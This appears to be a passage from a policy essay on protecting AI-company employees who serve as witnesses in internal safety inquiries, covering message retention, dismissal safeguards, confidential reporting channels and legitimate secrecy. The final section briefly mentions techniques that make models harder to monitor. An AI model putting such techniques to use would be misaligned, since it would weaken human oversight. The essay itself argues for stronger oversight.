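The law does not protect many of the people and conversations that matter to an inquiry, so developers have to cover them with their own rules. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI does not appear to have published such rules.

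A single page of written rules would be enough for most reviews. It should list the few subjects that staff may not discuss with reviewers, such as the design of unreleased models, and include a promise that nobody will be disciplined for discussing anything else. It should also name someone who will answer questions within a day. Staff and reviewers should communicate through a channel that keeps every message but that managers can't read. If the company suspects a leak, an independent person can open the relevant messages. This would protect employees as well as secrets, because the messages could clear someone who was wrongly suspected. Disappearing messages may protect against thieves, but they also destroy that evidence. If Korbak and Balesni had used a channel that kept their messages, the record could now show what they told Greenblatt.

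If independent directors must approve the dismissal of a witness, the rule should also cover employees who help run the inquiry, as Korbak and Balesni did. The protection should last for some months after the report comes out, because the company could delay retaliation. The directors can ask, as a court would, whether the company would dismiss someone in the same position who had never spoken to an investigator. Before deciding, they should see how the company handled earlier cases. The company could still cut off a suspect's access to its systems the same day and suspend her on full pay, so volunteering as a witness would do little to protect an employee who had stolen from it.

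A company that dismisses an employee should give her a letter stating which rule she broke, what she did and when. Company lawyers will dislike this because the letter could become evidence. They may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. He says the company told him explicitly what he had done wrong, and Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse. A company could conclude that explaining less is safer, so it needs to promise the letter before it has anyone to dismiss. The letter can stay private unless the employee publishes it, and it can describe a secret document by type without revealing its contents.

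Witnesses also need a confidential way to reach the board. SB 53's anonymous channel helps, but anonymity doesn't protect people much in a small team. If three people were on duty when an alarm went off, any report about it must have come from one of them or someone they told. An outside lawyer or former judge could receive reports for the board's committee and ask for a whole month's records, so that managers can't tell which night prompted the request.

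Searches of witnesses' phones need limits because a security team looking through a witness's messages for a leak may also find out which of her colleagues have spoken to a regulator. An outside examiner should do the search, look only for the suspected leak, and keep everything else from the company.

### When is secrecy legitimate?

AI developers have good reasons to guard some information. The design of a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Secrecy can also help safety. After The Information's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about starting a race among companies to build models that nobody can monitor. A researcher who leaked details of a technique for building such models as a warning could help other companies copy it.

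These reasons justify strict rules about model designs, customer data and unrepaired flaws, but they seldom apply to evidence about who gave a warning and who approved a restart. If the evidence does include a trade secret, federal law gives people immunity for disclosing it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Disputes are hardest when the design itself is the danger. If an executive chose a technique that made a model harder to monitor, an inquiry would have to examine both the choice and the technique, and a general ban on discussing model design would protect that executive. A company could let staff take such concerns to a technical expert who works for the board, has signed a confidentiality agreement and is independent of the executives. The expert could then tell the directors how dangerous the technique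 was and who had approved it, while keeping its technical details out of the written report.
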